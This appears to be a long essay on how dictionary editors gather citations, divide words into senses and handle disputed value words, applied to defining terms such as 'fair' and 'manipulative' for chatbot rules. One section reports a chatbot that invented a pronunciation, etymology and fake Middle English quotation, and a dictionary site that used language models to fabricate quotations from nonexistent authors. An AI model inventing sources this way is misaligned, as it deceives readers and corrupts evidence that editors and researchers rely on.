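Twenty-nine citations in a file of 16 million were enough for "side-eye" because the 29 writers had little to do with one another. If one columnist had used the word all 29 times, the citations would have been evidence of that columnist's habits rather than of general use. Merriam-Webster may reject a word if all its citations come from a single source. Condorcet's theorem similarly requires voters to decide independently.

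Even a large corpus can give a misleading picture of usage if its sources are unbalanced or change over time. In Herman and colleagues' Irish corpus, 88% of the text comes from one website, so a change in that site's house style would look like a change in Irish. They tell users to check which feeds a word comes from when its frequency rises. The compilers' own decisions can also look like trends in usage. In one corpus, the raw count for "vaccine" has been markedly lower since 2023, which they attribute to their replacement of one set of news sources with another.

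Editors can also record a minority use that a vote would discard, if the evidence for it is spread over years and places. Suppose an editor has 500 citations of "manipulative" applied to persuasion. In 400 the writer means influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, and in 100 the writer means influence that serves the speaker at the listener's expense. If the 100 come from dozens of publications over ten years, the editor has good grounds for a second sense. Now suppose annotators are divided in the same proportion. A majority of five chosen at random will follow the larger sense 94% of the time, so the labels will rarely reflect the smaller one. Literary Hub's *How a Dictionary Got Into the Marriage Equality Debate* recounts that Merriam-Webster's editors gave "marriage" a separate subsense for same-sex couples after hundreds of citations had accumulated. The entry criteria didn't require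 most writers to use the word that way.

This protection has limits. Merriam-Webster's editors may reject a word that appears only in one field's specialist publications, and Tes' *How new words get into dictionaries* (2006) lists even distribution among the basic tests. A word that only nurses use, however consistently, could therefore stay out of a general dictionary for decades. *How New Words Get Added To Dictionary.com* also requires "a widely agreed-upon meaning", a test that a new word for a value may fail if people dispute its meaning as soon as it appears.

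### Citations compared with annotations

The writer in *Essence* used "side-eye" to say something about shoes, not to help anyone define it. She picked the word over the alternatives and trusted her readers to understand it. An annotator judges whether a word fits a text, but a researcher has chosen the word, the text and the permitted answers. Those choices affect the result, as the fuller guidelines did in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, whereas no editor's question could have influenced what a Seattle newspaper printed in 1967.

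Annotation has its own large advantages for a developer. Citations mostly show where people apply a word and seldom show where they considered it and decided against it, so an editor with thousands of citations for "manipulative" may still not know whether speakers would apply it to a chatbot that lists true facts about repair costs but leaves out the guarantee. A developer can show an annotator that reply and ask. Annotators can also judge cases that nobody has written about, and they can all judge the same case, whereas each citation describes a different one.

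People who write "manipulative" are usually complaining about someone. An editor can learn from their sentences what they object to, but can't verify their account of the events, which the accused person may remember differently.

### Whose writing gets into the files

Merriam-Webster's editors collect examples from Twitter and Reddit, but Brewster says they aim to define established words "as reflected especially in published, edited text". She reasons that a word that keeps appearing there is likely to last. Oxford Dictionaries' *How do you decide if new words should enter the dictionary?* likewise asks for a print or online source and doesn't count a word that someone has only heard in conversation. This could be a serious gap for value words, because people accuse each other of being manipulative in private, while a newspaper is more likely to print the word when it concerns a politician.

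The choice of what to read has shaped the OED. James Murray, its first main editor from 1879, was keen on newspapers, but the university press's governing delegates repeatedly urged him to keep to "great writers", according to *Policy and practice* from Hertford College, Oxford. Chance also affected which sources the dictionary quotes. A volunteer named Collier sent in so many cuttings from his local paper, the Brisbane *Courier Mail*, that the OED now quotes it more than Virginia Woolf, according to Sarah Ogilvie, as excerpted in Goodreads' *The Dictionary People Quotes*.

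Researchers have most closely studied the shortage of women among quoted authors. The Life of Words' *Sex in the OED* describes an early sample of 300 quotations, of which 14 (4.7%) were by women. *Top female sources*, from Hertford College, Oxford, counts only 28 women on the dictionary's June 2019 list of its 1,000 most quoted authors and works. But the sample is very small, and the list leaves out everyone quoted only once or twice.

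Williams (2023), in *Women's Words and the Words of Women in the Oxford English Dictionary*, used a far larger set of 1.41 million quotations in the current edition, all from books published after 1700 under a named author. About 17,600 women are quoted exactly once in this set, and they account for 10% of the quotations by women. These figures imply that women wrote about one in eight of the quotations, well above 4.7%. The two shares aren't directly comparable, though, because Williams left out the earlier centuries, when few women published.

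Whether one in eight is too few depends on how much women were publishing. Among new British novels whose author's gender is known, women wrote between 32% and 64% in each decade from 1780 to 1819. Novels are only one kind of book, so Williams also compares the OED with large library catalogues. A low share could come from publishers' choices as well as editors', but the choice of quotations is harder to excuse. Charlotte Brewer, whose research Williams discusses, found that the OED often quoted women for eccentric or domestic vocabulary rather than normal usage. An editor defining "cruel" from such quotations would have less evidence of what women ordinarily meant by it.

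The OED's readers now also cover women's writing, wills, account books, diaries and letters, according to *OED3 quotation sources* (Hertford College, Oxford, 2007). *Men and women compared*, also from Hertford College, expresses doubt that this can correct the balance unless the editors also prune their enormous stock of quotations from canonical male writers.

Even a carefully sampled corpus can mislead someone who forgets what it is a sample of. Around 1970, lexicographers preparing the *American Heritage School Dictionary* used computers to analyse 10,000 passages of 500 words each from children's schoolbooks. One of the editors, Alma Graham, reported that masculine pronouns outnumbered feminine ones by almost four to one, and by nearly two to one even in home economics. The use of "he" for people in general explained little of this. According to the Washington Examiner, the editors checked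 100,000 words and found that only 3% to 4% of the instances of "he" were generic. Leaving those out would lower a four-to-one ratio to about 3.9 to one. Graham's explanation was that most of the books' subjects were men and boys. The count accurately measured what schoolbook authors chose to write about, and an editor who took typical example sentences from those books would have passed that choice on to another set of children.

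### "Rabid feminist"

In January 2016, Michael Oman-Reagan, a doctoral student in anthropology, looked up "rabid" in his MacBook's dictionary, which Oxford Dictionaries supplied, and found the example "a rabid feminist". He asked on Twitter whether Oxford might change it. Oxford's account replied, "If only there were a word to describe how strongly you felt about feminism". He later found "a nagging wife", "the rising shrill of women's voices", and male pronouns in the example for "doctor" but female ones for housework.

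*The Power of the Dictionary*, by Oman-Reagan, Shulist and Proctor, gives both the complainants' side and Oxford's explanation. Katherine Connor Martin, who headed Oxford's American dictionaries, said that the editors chose the examples from a corpus of about 2.5 billion words rather than writing them, using software that identified the most typical uses of each word.

Oxford itself pointed out a weakness in that defence. In tweets that the Daily Dot (2016) reproduced, it apologised for having been "flippant" and added that "rabid fan" now had the highest frequency in its corpus. "Now" may mean that "rabid feminist" had been more typical when an editor picked it. Either way, an editor chose it from many candidates in the corpus and left it in place. The poet Nordette Adams had complained about the same example in 2014, with little effect.

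Martin called the phrase "a poorly chosen example" because the controversy distracted readers from the meaning of the word. Oxford replaced it on its website and rewrote other examples, so that "shrill" now described a laugh and "nagging" described parents. "Nagging wife" may well be a typical phrase in English, and if so, Oxford gave up some typicality to avoid repeating an insult. Oman-Reagan and colleagues argue that readers treat a dictionary's examples as a picture of what is normal, which is a reason to make that trade. The pattern still belongs in the evidence, because an editor who never saw it couldn't warn readers about it.

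### Machine-written text

A person wrote Oxford's sentence, but *The challenge of AI-generated neology* (Poix and Shevchenko, 2025) describes dictionary quotations that were generated by AI. Poix and Shevchenko were studying new French nouns ending in "-ance" and looked for evidence of "apeurance", roughly "afearance". They found two uses in obscure books, from 1930 and 2016, and an anonymous example in the French Wiktionary. They then found three polished literary quotations in the online dictionary *La langue française*, attributed to Henri de la Fontel, Claire Valmont and Étienne Lebrun, none of whom exists. The site's founder explained that for less than a year it had used OpenAI's models to invent quotations where it had no real ones, and the site has since removed them.

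The site had labeled each quotation as fictional. Without those labels, an editor would have counted five named authors instead of two, and the word would have looked better established under a test meant to guard against a single enthusiastic source. Machine-written text on the open web rarely carries such a label. One model may produce a thousand articles that appear on a thousand sites, but they are not independent evidence of how people use a word.

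Lexicographers have suggested several ways of dealing with this. Herman and colleagues exclude websites whose content is machine-generated, and a person checks each site before adding it. This should catch wholly automated sites, but it is less likely to catch a newspaper whose reporters start drafting with a chatbot a year after it was added. Milička (2025) reports on AI-Brown, a corpus of machine-written text built to match an existing corpus of human English. Keeping the two separate lets researchers measure how the machine's English differs. This would help an editor recognise a suspicious rise in a word's use, but not whether a particular sentence was machine-written. Poix and Shevchenko put more weight on provenance, and contrast invented quotations with the OED's listed and traceable sources.

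Rare uses are probably the most at risk. Oxford Languages' *Human-curated vs AI-generated language data* (2026) cites a 2024 *Nature* paper by Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models trained repeatedly on machine output lose rare patterns first. Oxford Languages says that slang, dialect and technical terms therefore disappear faster than everyday vocabulary. It sells human-curated data, so it has an interest in saying this, and the finding concerns models, not dictionaries. But if such models produce more of the text in a corpus, editors will find fewer citations to support minority senses.

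Lexicographers still use language models as assistants. Ogrodniczuk and Czerski (2026) think manual methods can no longer keep up, so in *Can LLMs Automate the Neologism Life Cycle?* they test models on describing new Polish words. Editors can check the evidence when a model sorts real citations, but not when it supplies the citations itself, and its output can be very convincing. When Poix and Shevchenko asked a chatbot about "afearance", it produced a pronunciation, an etymology and a sentence supposedly from a Middle English text, although the sentence was in modern English.

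Old citation files have become more valuable for this reason, since their sources, such as the *Seattle Daily Times* of 1967, predate language models. But they don't help editors define new uses, such as what people mean when they call a chatbot manipulative.

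## How editors divide a word into senses

An editor with several hundred citations for one word has to decide how many definitions to write. *I don't believe in word senses* (Kilgarriff 2008, first published in 1997) describes how lexicographers usually do this. The editor calls up a concordance and sorts the lines into clusters, so that the lines in each cluster have a lot in common with one another and little with the rest. The editor then works out why the lines in each cluster belong together, moves lines where necessary, and turns the results into definitions.

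Editors sort the lines first and try to state their criteria afterwards, an attempt Kilgarriff calls "fallible". An editor may put two lines together without being able to say why.

### Clues in the context

Sue Atkins and Michael Rundell, each with decades of experience editing dictionaries, tried to state the criteria for dividing a word into senses in a handbook, *The Oxford Guide to Practical Lexicography* (2008). In a review of the book, Szczepaniak (2008) lists two kinds of clue. External clues concern the text as a whole, such as its subject or the writer's dialect. Internal clues come from the text immediately around the word: its grammar, the words that typically accompany it and the forms it usually takes.

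| Clue | Word | What the editor sees | Senses it separates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the text | "bond" | Chemistry, finance or family life | A link between atoms, a kind of debt, an attachment |
| Grammar | "friendly" | "A friendly smile", but "friendly with the princess" | Pleasant in manner, on terms of friendship |
| Typical companions | "forge" | Passports and signatures, or alliances and friendships | To copy fraudulently, to create something lasting |
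| Preferred form | "acquit" | Usually passive, or always with "himself" or "herself" | To clear in court, to perform well or badly |

A word's companions can also show an editor a pattern that introspection would probably miss, because speakers may follow it without noticing. In Atkins and Rundell's examples, people mostly build up good things, such as a business or someone's confidence, while the things that build up by themselves are mostly bad, such as tension, backlogs and poisons in the blood.

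The method should work on some value words too. "Fair" describes how someone reaches a decision in phrases like "fair trial", "fair hearing" and "fair referee", but what someone ends up with in "fair share", "fair price" and "fair wage". An editor who sorted a few hundred lines by the noun that follows "fair" would find two large clusters, and many lines that fit neither.

### Lumping and splitting

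Lexicographers call it lumping when they put two patterns of use under one definition, and splitting when they give each its own. For some words the choice is easy. Atkins and Rundell compared the entries for "party" in four dictionaries for learners of English and found the same four main senses in all of them: a political organisation, a social event, a group doing something together, and a side in a legal agreement or dispute.

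"Overwhelm" is more typical. One dictionary for advanced learners gives it five senses and another gives it two, although both drew on large corpora. Some corpus lines fit more than one sense wherever an editor draws the boundary. People who were "overwhelmed by farewell messages and gifts" may have received more than they could deal with, felt strong emotion, or, most likely, both.

Atkins and Rundell recommend dividing a word into fine senses at first, because merging two senses later is easier than splitting one. *An Analysis of The Oxford Guide to Practical Lexicography* (de Schryver, 2008) explains that in their method, editors work in two stages. One team records its analysis of the corpus in a large database, and a second team takes from it what a particular dictionary's readers need. Another team can later use the same database to write a different dictionary. A developer who keeps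 only the finished definition of a value word discards the equivalent of that database.

Kilgarriff says that a cluster of uses qualifies as a printed sense if it is frequent enough and if readers couldn't easily predict it from the senses they already know. He tried this on "handbag", which occurs 715 times in the British National Corpus, counting its plural and verb forms. About 97% of the uses are ordinary. The other couple of dozen include a restaurant's name, similes, political remarks about Margaret Thatcher, handbags as weapons, and a passing mention in music journalism of a style of dance music from around 1990. Readers couldn't have predicted the musical sense from the ordinary one, but it was too rare for a general dictionary. Kilgarriff adds that a dictionary of 1990s music journalism would have included it.

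The typical mistake in splitting is to treat a context as a meaning. *Webster's Third* gave the noun "rot" a separate sense for the fall of several cricket wickets in quick succession. Its editors had probably seen citations in which a batsman was out and "the rot set in". But people say the same of neighbourhoods and presidencies, and the word means a process of decline in all of them. An editor of value words could easily make this mistake with "cruel" by writing separate definitions for cruel landlords and cruel teachers. Patrick Hanks, a lexicographer who worked on the Oxford dictionaries, thinks his colleagues are too ready to add a definition for each citation that doesn't fit. *Do Word Meanings Exist?* (Hanks 2000) notes that they less often ask whether they could widen an existing one.

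### The entry for "marriage"

Merriam-Webster's editors faced that choice with "marriage" around 2000, while preparing the eleventh edition of their *Collegiate Dictionary*. Kory Stamper, an editor there, recounts the history in Literary Hub. The existing definition covered a union with someone of the opposite sex, "as husband or wife", but the files held hundreds of citations in which the word referred to same-sex couples, and more arrived every day. The editors could widen the definition or add another. They added a subsense for being united with someone of the same sex "in a relationship like that of a traditional marriage", and published it in 2003.

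One of their reasons was that writers were using a single word for both an arrangement that was legal throughout the country and one whose legal status was in dispute. In 2000 no American state allowed same-sex couples to marry, although Vermont had introduced civil unions, and most of the citations touched on whether such marriages were or should be legal.

The other reason was linguistic. Before the 1990s, writers seldom put words like "gay", "same-sex" or "heterosexual" in front of "marriage". By 2000 all of these were common, and by 2003 "gay" and "same-sex" were its two most frequent modifiers. Stamper reasoned that writers who add such words are keeping two uses apart. If writers had increasingly used "marriage" alone for any committed couple, the editors would have concluded that the two uses were merging.

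This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a modifier shows only that writers want to tell two things apart. They may still regard both as kinds of the same thing. Drivers distinguish electric cars from petrol cars, for example, but "car" doesn't have a separate sense for each.

Kilgarriff describes a more direct test. "Mary arrived with a pike and so did Agnes" can mean that both women brought a fish or that both brought a weapon, but not that they brought one of each, so "pike" has two senses. Most speakers today would hear nothing odd in "Anna got married last year and so did Ben", said of two people who each married a woman. Some speakers in 2000 would have objected that Anna wasn't really married, but nobody would have heard a pun. This suggests that the word has one sense and that people disagreed about whom it covers. Kilgarriff also warns that such tests are least reliable where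 people's intuitions are unclear, so this one might not have settled the matter for the editors at the time.

Other dictionaries had already handled the same development differently. In 2000 the OED's editors kept their definition, since "the condition of being a husband or wife" did not specify the sex of the partner, and added a usage note on same-sex relationships. The *American Heritage Dictionary* that year included a union with "the customary but usually not the legal force of marriage". In 2009 its editors covered opposite-sex and same-sex couples in one definition, but limited same-sex marriage to "some jurisdictions". The editors were all describing the same language, so the evidence of use can't have determined any of these solutions.

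At first, Merriam-Webster received hardly any complaints about the new subsense, fewer than about the inclusion of "phat" in the same 2003 edition. Then, on 18 March 2009, hundreds of emails arrived in one morning and crashed Stamper's email program. The conservative news site WorldNetDaily had run a story accusing the company of resolving the argument over same-sex marriage by writing a new definition. Stamper soon had more than 500 complaints to answer, some of them threatening. Most of the people who wrote in said that because same-sex marriage was immoral or illegal, a definition of it must be wrong too.

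Many of them also expected the Supreme Court to look the word up. Stamper checked four of the Court's main decisions on gay rights and same-sex marriage and found dictionary definitions of "marriage" in only one, *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 case that established a right to same-sex marriage nationwide. Chief Justice Roberts's dissent quoted two definitions, which came from an 1828 dictionary and an 1891 law dictionary, not from the entry that caused the protest.

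From about 2012, Stamper began to receive as many complaints from people who wanted a single gender-neutral sense as from people who thought gay marriage was ruining America. Those who wanted a single sense had a reasonable case, because "like that of a traditional marriage" treats one kind of marriage as the standard and describes the other by its resemblance to it. The citations gave the editors good evidence that writers distinguished the two, but didn't require that wording.

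More recent entries lump the two together. The American Heritage Dictionary's *marriage* begins with "a legal union between two persons" and mentions the former restriction in the United States as history. The children's definition in Merriam-Webster's *Marriage* refers to people "united as spouses". The Britannica Dictionary's *marriage* also has one sense for any two spouses, with a note that the definition "continues to be highly controversial". The examples under that sense include "a same-sex marriage", although the modifier once helped to justify a separate sense.

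### Whether senses exist at all

Kilgarriff took his title from a remark that Atkins made at a workshop in 1994. She later wrote the handbook's instructions for finding word senses. The remark and the instructions are largely compatible, because she and Rundell, as quoted by de Schryver, describe dictionary senses as attempts to "impose some order on this babel".

Kilgarriff argues that the citations are the basic facts about a word, and that senses are groups of citations someone has made for a purpose. A different purpose would produce different groups, and without any purpose there would be no reason to prefer one grouping to another. Dictionary editors group citations for general readers, who expect a numbered list and often want it to settle an argument. These expectations favour sharp boundaries between senses, whether or not the word has them. In a later chapter, *Word Senses*, Kilgarriff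 (2006) repeats that there is no decisive way to tell where one sense ends and the next begins.

Hanks reached a similar view after more than 30 years of writing definitions. He took 1,000 random uses of the noun "bank" from the British National Corpus and found none in which a reader could have confused the riverside with the financial institution. But many uses did not fully fit either definition. A blood bank stores things for safekeeping but handles no money, and a bank of lights has nothing to do with a river.

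Hanks proposed replacing definitions with lists of features. For "bank" in the financial sense, these include being an institution, occupying a large building, keeping things safe, dealing in money and employing staff. Each use of the word draws on some of these features, and none is necessary. Hanks calls this list a "meaning potential", and holds that a word has an actual meaning only when somebody uses it.

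One of Hanks's examples shows that a single use of a word can fit two numbered senses at once. To check something can mean to inspect it or to hold it back, and dictionaries list these separately. He found a sentence about two European bodies that were mainly advisory and had "very little checking power". The bodies could do little of either. An ordinary reader has no reason to choose between the two senses, but an annotator told to pick one would have to.

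The sceptics' case is stronger for some words than for others. Kilgarriff accepts that nearly anyone with a reason to care about a sentence containing "pike" will need to know whether it is about the fish or the weapon. "Culture" is at the other extreme. He cites Penelope Stock, who found that dictionaries divided the word in quite different ways and thought that people find it handy because its possible meanings aren't clearly separated. Many value words are probably like "culture". A politician who promises fair taxes can appeal both to voters who want everyone to follow the same rules and to voters who want the rich to pay more.

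Kilgarriff's conclusion means that a developer need not copy a dictionary's senses into a specification. The developer wants to guide a model's behaviour, so a distinction between two senses is worth making when they would lead the model to act differently. By that standard, the difference between a fair procedure and a fair share matters a great deal, even if a pocket dictionary defines "fair" as "just" in both cases.

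### How often people agree on a sense

Computational linguists have asked many annotators to match words in ordinary text to the senses in a fixed list. The list often comes from WordNet, a Princeton University database of English that divides common words into very fine senses. Benjamin Snyder and Martha Palmer reported in 2004 that annotators using WordNet senses for a research competition agreed on 72.5% of words. Palmer, Hoa Trang Dang and Christiane Fellbaum later examined a set of verbs on which agreement was about 71%. When they merged closely related senses into groups, agreement rose to about 82%.

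The OntoNotes project, which built a large annotated collection of text, required annotators to agree on how to apply a word's senses. Two annotators tested each word's senses on a sample of 50 sentences. If they agreed on fewer than 90%, a linguist revised the senses and the annotators tried again.

Coarser senses improve agreement partly because merging two senses removes any disagreement about which of them applies, so the percentage can rise but never fall. A list with one sense per word would produce perfect agreement but provide no information. The OntoNotes rule also selects for distinctions that people find easy. High agreement is good evidence that annotators can apply a set of senses, but not that the set contains the distinctions somebody needs.

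Ide and Wilks argue in *Making Sense About Sense* (2011) that language software mostly needs only the broadest distinctions, roughly those between unrelated words with the same spelling. That may be true of software that has to tell a riverbank from a lender, but such distinctions are too broad for a value word. They would separate "fair" meaning just from "fair" meaning a carnival, which no annotator confuses, but would not separate fair procedures from fair shares.

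Another response to disagreement is to stop making annotators choose a single sense. In 2009 Katrin Erk, Diana McCarthy and Nicholas Gaylord asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each WordNet sense of a word fitted a given sentence. The ratings correlated with labels from earlier projects in which annotators picked a single best sense, so people were not answering at random. But how they used the scale weakened the case for clear boundaries between senses, as one would expect from Hanks's "checking power". When annotators must pick one sense, two who both think the same two senses apply might pick different ones, and the researchers would record a disagreement that didn't exist.

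Language models are now good at choosing which listed sense a word has in a given sentence. Domenico Meconi and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 matched systems built specially for this task. When the models could explain a word's meaning in their own words, accuracy reached 98%. Developers have since released much stronger models, so a current model could probably sort thousands of citations of "fair" into senses that an editor had already written. The standard tests don't show whether it would divide the word into senses well, because researchers give the model the list. The tests also count only one sense, or occasionally a few, as correct for each use, so the scores depend on the judgment of the people who labelled the answers.

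### What a division into senses can settle

Suppose two families apply for the last place in a school's after-school club, and a chatbot advises the head teacher to draw lots. One rater labels the advice fair, while another labels it unfair because one of the families has no other childcare. A third rater's label would create a majority without explaining why the first two disagreed.

A developer who had divided "fair" into senses in advance could ask both raters whether the chatbot recommended an impartial procedure and whether the result would give each family what it was due. They could answer each question on a scale, as in the 2009 experiment, so that nobody had to choose a single sense. Both raters might well say that drawing lots is impartial and that it takes no account of need. They would then agree about the chatbot's advice, and their original labels would have differed only because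 each rater had answered a different question. The same procedure would separate the raters who read "manipulative" in two ways.

The developer would still have to decide whether the rule "be fair" requires one kind of fairness, requires both, or gives one priority in certain cases. If 70% of the examples in a corpus concerned procedures, users would perhaps be more likely to expect "fair" to refer to procedures, but that would not justify the school ignoring a family's need for childcare.

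Dividing the word can also misrepresent a disagreement. Both raters might be thinking about fair shares, but one believes places should go to the neediest family and the other believes they should go to whoever applied first. An editor could find citations for each view and write two subsenses, "according to need" and "according to order of application". The raters would be unlikely to accept this as an explanation of their disagreement, because each thinks the other is mistaken about what is fair. Having both definitions in the dictionary would not end the argument. Merriam-Webster already had a separate subsense of "marriage" for each kind of couple, and readers on both sides kept writing to it about the word.

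## How editors treat words whose meaning is in dispute

People who argue over a value word often know that others use it differently but still think their own use is the right one. Philosophers have explained this in at least three ways.

### Gallie's essentially contested concepts

In *Essentially Contested Concepts*, the philosopher Gallie (1956) compared two arguments about a picture. People arguing over whether the artist worked in oils or tempera agree about what the words mean and can examine the paint. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they may also disagree about what "work of art" properly covers. Gallie observed that this second argument continues even after somebody points out that rival schools of critics use the phrase for different purposes.

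He called concepts like this essentially contested, meaning that using them properly "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses". He thought the disputes were genuine, because people support their positions with respectable arguments even though no argument can settle the matter. He gave seven conditions:

1. The word credits something with being a valuable achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
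3. People can rank those parts differently without absurdity.
4. What counts as the achievement can change with circumstances, in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each side knows that others dispute its use, and has some grasp of their criteria.
6. The rival uses all derive from an original example, or "exemplar", whose authority every side accepts.
7. Competition between the sides plausibly helps to sustain or develop what the exemplar achieved.

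One of his examples is democracy. Some people think it mainly means that a majority can choose and remove governments, others that any citizen can reach high office, whatever their race, creed or sex, and others that citizens take a continuous part in political life. All three groups claim to be continuing the same long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, which includes the French Revolution. Even if an editor printed an accurate sense of "democracy" for each group, they would still argue about which countries deserve the name.

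The main objection to Gallie is that he may have mistaken confusion for disagreement. He raised it himself, using an imaginary bowling game in which nobody keeps score and the champions are whoever plays best. One team specialises in speed and another in direction, and each has supporters who call it the true champions. A critic could reply that the teams only think they are playing the same game, since one is trying to bowl fast and the other to bowl straight. Gallie answers with his sixth condition, by which the teams are playing the same game if both learned it by imitating the same admired earlier players, whose bowling was both fast and straight.

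Later philosophers doubted that this was enough. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, quotes Ernest Gellner and John Gray, who saw no general way to tell an essentially contested concept from a muddled one. Pennanen, in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*, asks why the two sides' uses should count as uses of one concept if they differ enough to cause a dispute.

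Evnine defends Gallie with the example of "Christianity". Some people in the United States find its essence in self-reliance and personal responsibility, and others find it in charity and forgiveness. Both groups claim to be heirs to a tradition that includes the Bible and Jesus, and Evnine describes them as fighting over "who gets to keep the family silver". Giving each group its own word would therefore satisfy neither.

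This defence works best for words whose history people want to inherit. An exemplar is harder to find for "harm" or "manipulative", and neither word is used to credit anyone with an achievement, so on a strict reading they fail the first condition too. Pennanen notes that some later writers consider Gallie's restriction to praise a mistake. "Fair" comes closer, since Gallie counted social justice among his examples. He found two rival descriptions of social justice: giving people what they merit, and sharing what people produce together so that everyone who co-operates can live decently.

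The bowling game also has something like a majority vote. At any time, one team has the largest and loudest group of supporters, and Gallie calls it the "effective champions". Everyone can agree on which team that is, but supporters of the other teams don't conclude that it plays best. They keep trying to win people over, and Gallie thought they could do so rationally. A fine performance by the speed team might convert a waverer and impress others without converting them.

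### Persuasive definitions

In 1938, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson described persuasive definitions. Someone using one takes a familiar word that carries strong feeling and changes what it describes but keeps the feeling, in order to redirect other people's attitudes.

ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition*, an entry in an online reference work on argumentation, recounts Stevenson's example of two people discussing a mutual friend. The first points out the friend's poor education, clumsy conversation and lack of literary references, and concludes that he has no culture. The second replies that he has imagination, sensitivity and originality, and is therefore "a man of far deeper culture" than many better-educated people. The second speaker still uses "culture" as praise, but redefines it to mean qualities the friend has.

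Stevenson describes only the second speaker as trying to persuade, as if the first were reporting facts. The ICAR entry objects that the first speaker is doing much the same, because defining culture by education and literary references excludes the friend, just as the newer definition includes him. The entry adds that the newer definition was perhaps a step in the word's development, and that dictionaries now print both definitions.

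For an editor, this objection means that "culture" acquires a new sense through widespread use, whatever the second speaker's motive. If only his friends use the word that way, it hasn't acquired one, but if hundreds of unconnected writers do, the editor has to record the new sense, even if every one of them began by trying to persuade somebody.

### Metalinguistic negotiation

*Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell 2013) starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher R. M. Hare. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals, who praise people as "good" for collecting many scalps. The missionary uses "good" for meek and gentle people. The missionary and the islanders clearly disagree, so Hare inferred that they must mean the same thing by "good". (Plunkett and Sundell distance themselves from the story's stereotypes.)

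Plunkett and Sundell argue that two people can mean different things by a word and still disagree, because each is pressing for their own way of using it. They call this a metalinguistic negotiation. Neither speaker has to talk about the word itself or propose a definition. A speaker can argue for a use of "good" that excludes killing just by saying "No, killing people is not good." Plunkett and Sundell's view resembles Stevenson's, but they don't share his theory that value words have a separate emotional meaning. They also think speakers can negotiate many other aspects of a word, such as where a vague term begins to apply.

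If they are right, separating two senses doesn't always resolve a disagreement. Suppose the five raters who judged the chatbot's replies learn that they were using two definitions of "manipulative". They might then agree on how each definition applies to each reply but still disagree about which one a rule against manipulation should use, and that may have been what they cared about all along.

Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that negotiating over how to use a word is neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. Both claims are plausible. If the missionary agreed to use "good" in the islanders' way, he would still want them to stop killing people, so the dispute can't be only about the word. And two people can argue about whether a hot dog is a sandwich even if they share the same values. Metalinguistic negotiation therefore explains how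 people can disagree while using a word in different senses, but not why the disagreement matters.

Disagreement over a word's meaning also makes citations harder to interpret. A writer who says that a bank's lending policy "is racism" may be applying a meaning she expects readers to share or urging them to adopt it, and the editor's citation is the same in both cases.

### An editor's options

Editors have to print some definition of a disputed word, however the dispute began. In *Meanings, Ideologies, and Learners' Dictionaries* (2014), Rosamund Moon, a linguist who helped to edit the Cobuild dictionaries for learners of English, examined what editors print for politically charged words. She compared the free online versions of four British learners' dictionaries with older dictionaries, including one from 1948 and the 1995 Cobuild, and used a corpus of 450 million words as evidence of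 use. Her examples, together with "marriage", cover the main options for treating such words.

| Option | Entry | What the editors did |
|---|---|---|
| Add a sense | "marriage", Merriam-Webster, 2003 | Gave same-sex couples a subsense |
| Widen a sense | "marriage", Macmillan | Extended the definition to "a similar relationship between people of the same sex" |
| Choose neutral category wording | "equality", Longman | Called it "a situation" |
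| Add a usage label | "materialism", Oxford | Marked it "usually disapproving" |
| Write a usage note | "girl", Macmillan | Explained that calling a young woman a girl may offend |

The entries for "equality" show how much can depend on the category word at the start of a definition. The Oxford entry defines equality as "the fact of being equal" in rights and status, which Moon thinks implies that people have achieved it. The Cambridge entry defines it as a "right", which suggests an ideal that people may not have achieved. The Longman entry uses "situation", which doesn't imply either an achievement or an ideal.

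Like Gove's entry for "ain't", Oxford's usage label for "materialism" records disapproval without expressing it. The label is accurate, since the word often appears near "greed", "selfishness", "crass" and "rampant" in Moon's corpus. Macmillan's editors defined the same word without mentioning disapproval. Oxford's editors did the same with "ethnocentric", which people generally use as a criticism.

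Usage notes can also give advice. Macmillan's advises readers not to call a young woman a "girl" if it would seem wrong to call a man of her age a "boy". Moon adds that not all women object, and that some prefer "girl" to "woman" in certain situations.

Moon describes the 1995 Cobuild team as strongly feminist, yet its entries for "boy" and "girl" were uneven. The team defined a boy as "a child who will grow up to be a man" and a girl as "a female child". They warned that some people find "girl" offensive when applied to young women, but left out the offensive use of "boy" to address an inferior.

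"Civilized" was harder than any of these. The corpus includes, for example, a call for "We British, and all civilised countries" to support America. An editor who describes this use faithfully may seem to endorse the idea that some societies are better than others, but a more inclusive definition would misreport what people mean. Moon calls the problem "near-insoluble". The Cobuild editors partly avoided it by beginning their definition, "If you describe a society as civilized, you mean that it is advanced", which attributes the judgement to the speaker. Moon questions the words "advanced" and "sensible" in that entry, but readers can at least see that somebody is making a judgement.

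Moon concludes that writing entries for such words is "essentially an ideological act". Her examples better support the narrower claim that this is true of some entries. For "civilized" and "equality", the evidence of use allows several defensible wordings, and an editor's choice among them can favour one view of society. For "ethnocentric", the evidence shows an omission by Oxford's editors that anybody could correct, whatever their politics. Moon also chose her entries to illustrate the problem, so the study doesn't show how often it arises.

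### "Sex", "gender" and "woman"

Editors of printed dictionaries had little room for long explanations, but online, Merriam-Webster's editors have added a lengthy usage note to the entries for "sex" and "gender". Brewster says they added it partly in response to questions and complaints from readers.

The note begins with the history of "gender", which was originally a grammatical term and then became a synonym for "sex" in the sense of being male or female. In the twentieth century "sex" also came to mean sexual intercourse, now its most common sense, and people began to use "gender" for the behavioural, cultural and psychological traits associated with one sex. The terms "gender identity" and "gender expression" came later, and eventually people began to use "gender" alone as a synonym for "gender identity".

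Many people have been taught to use "sex" for biology and "gender" for psychology and culture. According to the note, medical and technical writers tend to observe this distinction, but journalists and the general public often don't. This is more useful than a pair of definitions alone, because readers learn which writers are likely to use the words this way. For example, "gender differences" may mean something different in a medical journal than in a newspaper.

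"Woman" has caused two kinds of dispute, one of them over insults. *Vegan lexicography?* (Franklin, 2021) describes a petition in which more than 30,000 people asked Oxford University Press to revise an entry that listed "bint", "wench" and "bitch" as synonyms for "woman". The entry for "man" had no comparable list of insults for men. Oxford eventually replaced the derogatory examples and labelled a number of the terms "offensive". Readers could still learn that people use these words, and could now also see that others find them offensive.

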